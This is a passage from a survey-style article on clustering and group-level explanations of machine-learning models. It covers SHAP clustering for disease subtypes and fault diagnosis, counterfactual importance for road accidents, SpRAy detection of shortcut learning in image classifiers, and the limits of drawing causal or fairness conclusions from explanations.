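To test whether clustering can find unknown types of disease, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Clusters in Explanation Space*, used data whose types they already knew. They merged several classes into two, trained a random forest to tell the two apart, and clustered its SHAP scores. They then compared the clusters with the original classes by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one:

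| Data | Clusters of raw features | Clusters of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Images of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gene activity in cancers | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The cancer result is the most relevant to medicine. The data contained 60,498 measurements of gene activity for each of about 8,500 people, and the hidden classes were immune subtypes of the tumours. The gain was small for the brain scans, where the "subtypes" were quarters of the age range.

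The method works when the classifier needs different features to recognise each subtype. Suppose two subtypes of a disease raise the same blood marker but respond to different drugs. A classifier that separates sick people from healthy ones needs only the marker, so its explanations would be the same for both subtypes. Finding no clusters therefore would not prove that the disease has only one form.

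### Faults in factories and engines

In *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) worked with 59,077 images of measurements from a semiconductor factory. Experts had labelled about 1,000 of them as faulty, with two types of fault. They first clustered features extracted from the images, but this did not separate the faults. They then trained a classifier on the labels and clustered its SHAP scores, which put most examples of one fault in a single cluster and split most examples of the other between two clusters.

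The separation is partly circular, because the classifier had learned the same labels that the clusters reproduced. The split within one fault is more interesting, since the labels did not distinguish two kinds of it. With a weaker classifier, which detected only 73% of that fault's cases, most of the detected cases also fell into two clusters. Engineers could inspect both clusters to see whether they have different physical causes.

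The second study used simulated flights of jet engines. Cohen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which parts would fail and how long each engine would last, then clustered the explanations for 1,365 test flights. They described the 16 clusters with rules of at most two conditions. Twelve rules had a precision above 0.85, meaning that more than 85% of the flights matching each rule belonged to the cluster it described. The lowest precision was 0.53.

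One pair of rules may reveal a weakness in the model. An average altitude of about 12,200 feet separated the two clusters for remaining engine life almost perfectly. Altitude may be a proxy for route type, which could affect wear, or the network may be confusing flight conditions with wear. Running the simulator at different altitudes with an equally worn engine would show which explanation is right. Cohen and colleagues suggest adjusting for flight conditions, and they leave the root causes of failures to experts.

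### Road accidents

Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, measured importance with counterfactuals, which are altered copies of an instance that receive a different prediction. Their random forest classified 12,316 accidents in Addis Ababa as severe or minor with 83% accuracy. For each severe accident they generated *K* = 10 counterfactuals that the model classified as minor. The importance of feature *j* in a group of *N* accidents is the share of counterfactuals that change it:

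$$F_j=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\bigl[x'_{ikj}\ne x_{ij}\bigr]$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the original value and *x′<sub>ikj</sub>* is its value in the *k*th counterfactual.

Across 200 severe accidents, driving experience changed most often (34%), followed by the cause of the accident (33%) and the type of junction (29%). Keshtmand and colleagues then formed regions, each made up of one accident and its four nearest neighbours. The correlation between regional and global importance was 0.35 for a region of experienced drivers and 0.50 for one of inexperienced drivers. They conclude that global patterns may not apply in every region.

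Regions of five accidents are too small to establish this. The published frequencies vary so much between accidents that five chosen at random would have an expected correlation of only about 0.6 with the global figures. With nine features, correlations of 0.35 and 0.50 are both within the range expected by chance. The comparisons with SHAP and LIME do not show whether another five accidents would give similar results. Repeating the analysis with larger regions, and with random groups of the same size, would test this.

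### Shortcuts in image classifiers

The clearest successes involve classifiers that learned the wrong thing. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two models trained on a standard collection of photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) The paper uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to individual pixels and shows the result as a heatmap. Unlike black-box methods, this technique needs access to the model's internals.

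One model, an older type that is not a neural network, often recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. This shortcut could not be seen from accuracy, since the model scored 80.5% on horses and a neural network scored 81.6%. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

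They first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps. They found it again with their clustering method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which identified four strategies the model used to recognise horses. In two clusters, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, the model relied on the tag. In the third it relied on a horse and rider, and in the fourth on hurdles and similar surroundings.

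SpRAy's new discovery was that the neural network had learned to use the padding in aeroplane pictures. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge, which in aeroplane pictures usually produced plain blue strips. Manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 categories had missed the network's use of these strips, but the aeroplane heatmaps formed clearly separate clusters. Changing the way the margins were filled strongly affected the network's output.

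*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with a score that ranks classes by how distinctly their heatmaps cluster, so that people can inspect the most suspicious classes first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and attributes a shortcut to removing the skull from the images before training. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) also clusters relevance scores from a network's inner layers, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a fault or a valid strategy.

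Clustering can miss a shortcut that almost every image shares. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy on small data sets with very strong shortcuts. In one design, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the other faces had a faint one, which left only eight training images in each group of exceptions. SpRAy worked well on a simpler example where half the images of the digit zero were red, but it struggled with complex features and with very small groups. Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

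*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the shortcuts are unknown and differ between images. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes associated with a label in the training data, then tests whether the model relies on them. A model may ignore many such associations, which is why the editing test was needed to show that the model relied on the source tag in horse pictures.

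### Faults in hospital data

Lundberg and colleagues also looked for faults in a model's input data. They predicted the duration of 147,000 hospital procedures, training on the first year of data and testing on the next three. They used SHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its predictions, among the features and tracked each feature's share over time.

One test swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error hardly changed, but the error due to one room's label rose clearly. The method also revealed that the type of anaesthesia was missing for a group of procedures at one hospital, a real problem that nobody had noticed. Hospital records confirmed that a broken link between two parts of the software had left the field blank.

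### Whether group explanations help people

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reports one of the few direct tests with users. Participants saw counterfactuals for single instances, counterfactuals shared by a group of similar instances, or shared counterfactuals with a hint. Their accuracy rose significantly from the training phase to the test phase in all three conditions. It tended to rise more with group counterfactuals, but the differences were modest. The gains in confidence, satisfaction and trust were also modest.

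Participants were already accurate during training, which left little room for improvement. All three conditions included explanations, so practice could account for some of the rise. A fairer test would use harder questions and include people who received no explanation. A comparison group without explanations matters because earlier studies gave mixed support for counterfactuals, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022). In one study, people who saw counterfactuals predicted outcomes no better than people who saw no explanations.

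There is also little evidence from medical practice. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that only 16 reported an explanation method, and that reporting one did not show that the explanations were useful in clinical decisions. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) proposes showing doctors a group of comparable patients and their outcomes alongside a prediction. This resembles how doctors reason about cases, but whether it improves their decisions has not been tested.

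### From the model's behaviour to causes in the world

An explanation can describe a model correctly without identifying what causes the outcome. In the FLEX region of experienced drivers, 42% of the counterfactuals reduced the driver's experience to change the prediction to a minor accident. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident and that retesting them could help, but say that firm conclusions need further work with experts.

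Another explanation is possible because the data contain only accidents. Suppose that 1,000 new drivers have 8 minor accidents and 2 severe ones a year, while 1,000 experienced drivers have 3 minor accidents and 1 severe one. Experience halves the number of severe accidents but raises the share of accidents that are severe from 20% to 25%. A model trained only on accidents would associate experience with severity. Data on drivers who had no accidents would help to rule out this explanation, and a randomised trial of retesting would show whether the policy works.

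Medicine sometimes has such trials. In Lundberg and colleagues' kidney model, predicted risk began to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125. This pattern does not show that lowering blood pressure below that level would slow kidney disease. The SPRINT trial randomly assigned patients to a target below 120 or below 140. The lower target reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease, but kidney disease progressed at similar rates in both groups.

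### From a cohort's average to one member

In the kidney injury study, hypovolemia was the most common main cause in cluster 1, but 21 of the cluster's 30 patients had a different main cause. For seven of them, it was a drug. A doctor who relied on the cluster's label might give fluids to a patient who needed to stop taking a drug.

The patient's local explanation would show whether the cluster's average describes the model's prediction for that patient. Even a close match would not establish the cause of the injury, because the model learned to predict injuries, not their causes. Diagnosing the cause requires evidence about the patient, such as the response to fluids, the timing of drug treatment or a kidney biopsy.

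### From different explanations to unfair treatment

In the mortality model, being male raised the predicted risk of death about as much as being seven years older. The difference was largest around age 60. Men and women therefore have different explanations, but this alone does not make the model unfair. Men did tend to die younger, so a model without this difference could underestimate their risk, and they could receive too little preventive care as a result. Using the same prediction to set insurance prices would raise a different question of fairness.

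To support a claim of unfair treatment, an auditor would need to compare the model's errors for men and women, check whether the recorded outcomes are equally reliable for both, and examine the decisions based on the predictions. The auditor would also need a standard of fairness suited to those decisions.

If a sensitive attribute is not an explicit input, even showing that a model uses it can take a separate test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares an image model with a second model trained to predict the attribute. If the regions of the image have a similar order of importance in both models, the first model may be using the attribute as a shortcut, though the similarity would not be evidence of harm.

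Similar explanations do not prove fairness either. A lender's model might give income the same importance for two groups of applicants, even though the records understate income more often in one group. The model would then reject creditworthy people in that group more often. Comparing error rates could reveal the problem even though the cohort explanations would look the same.
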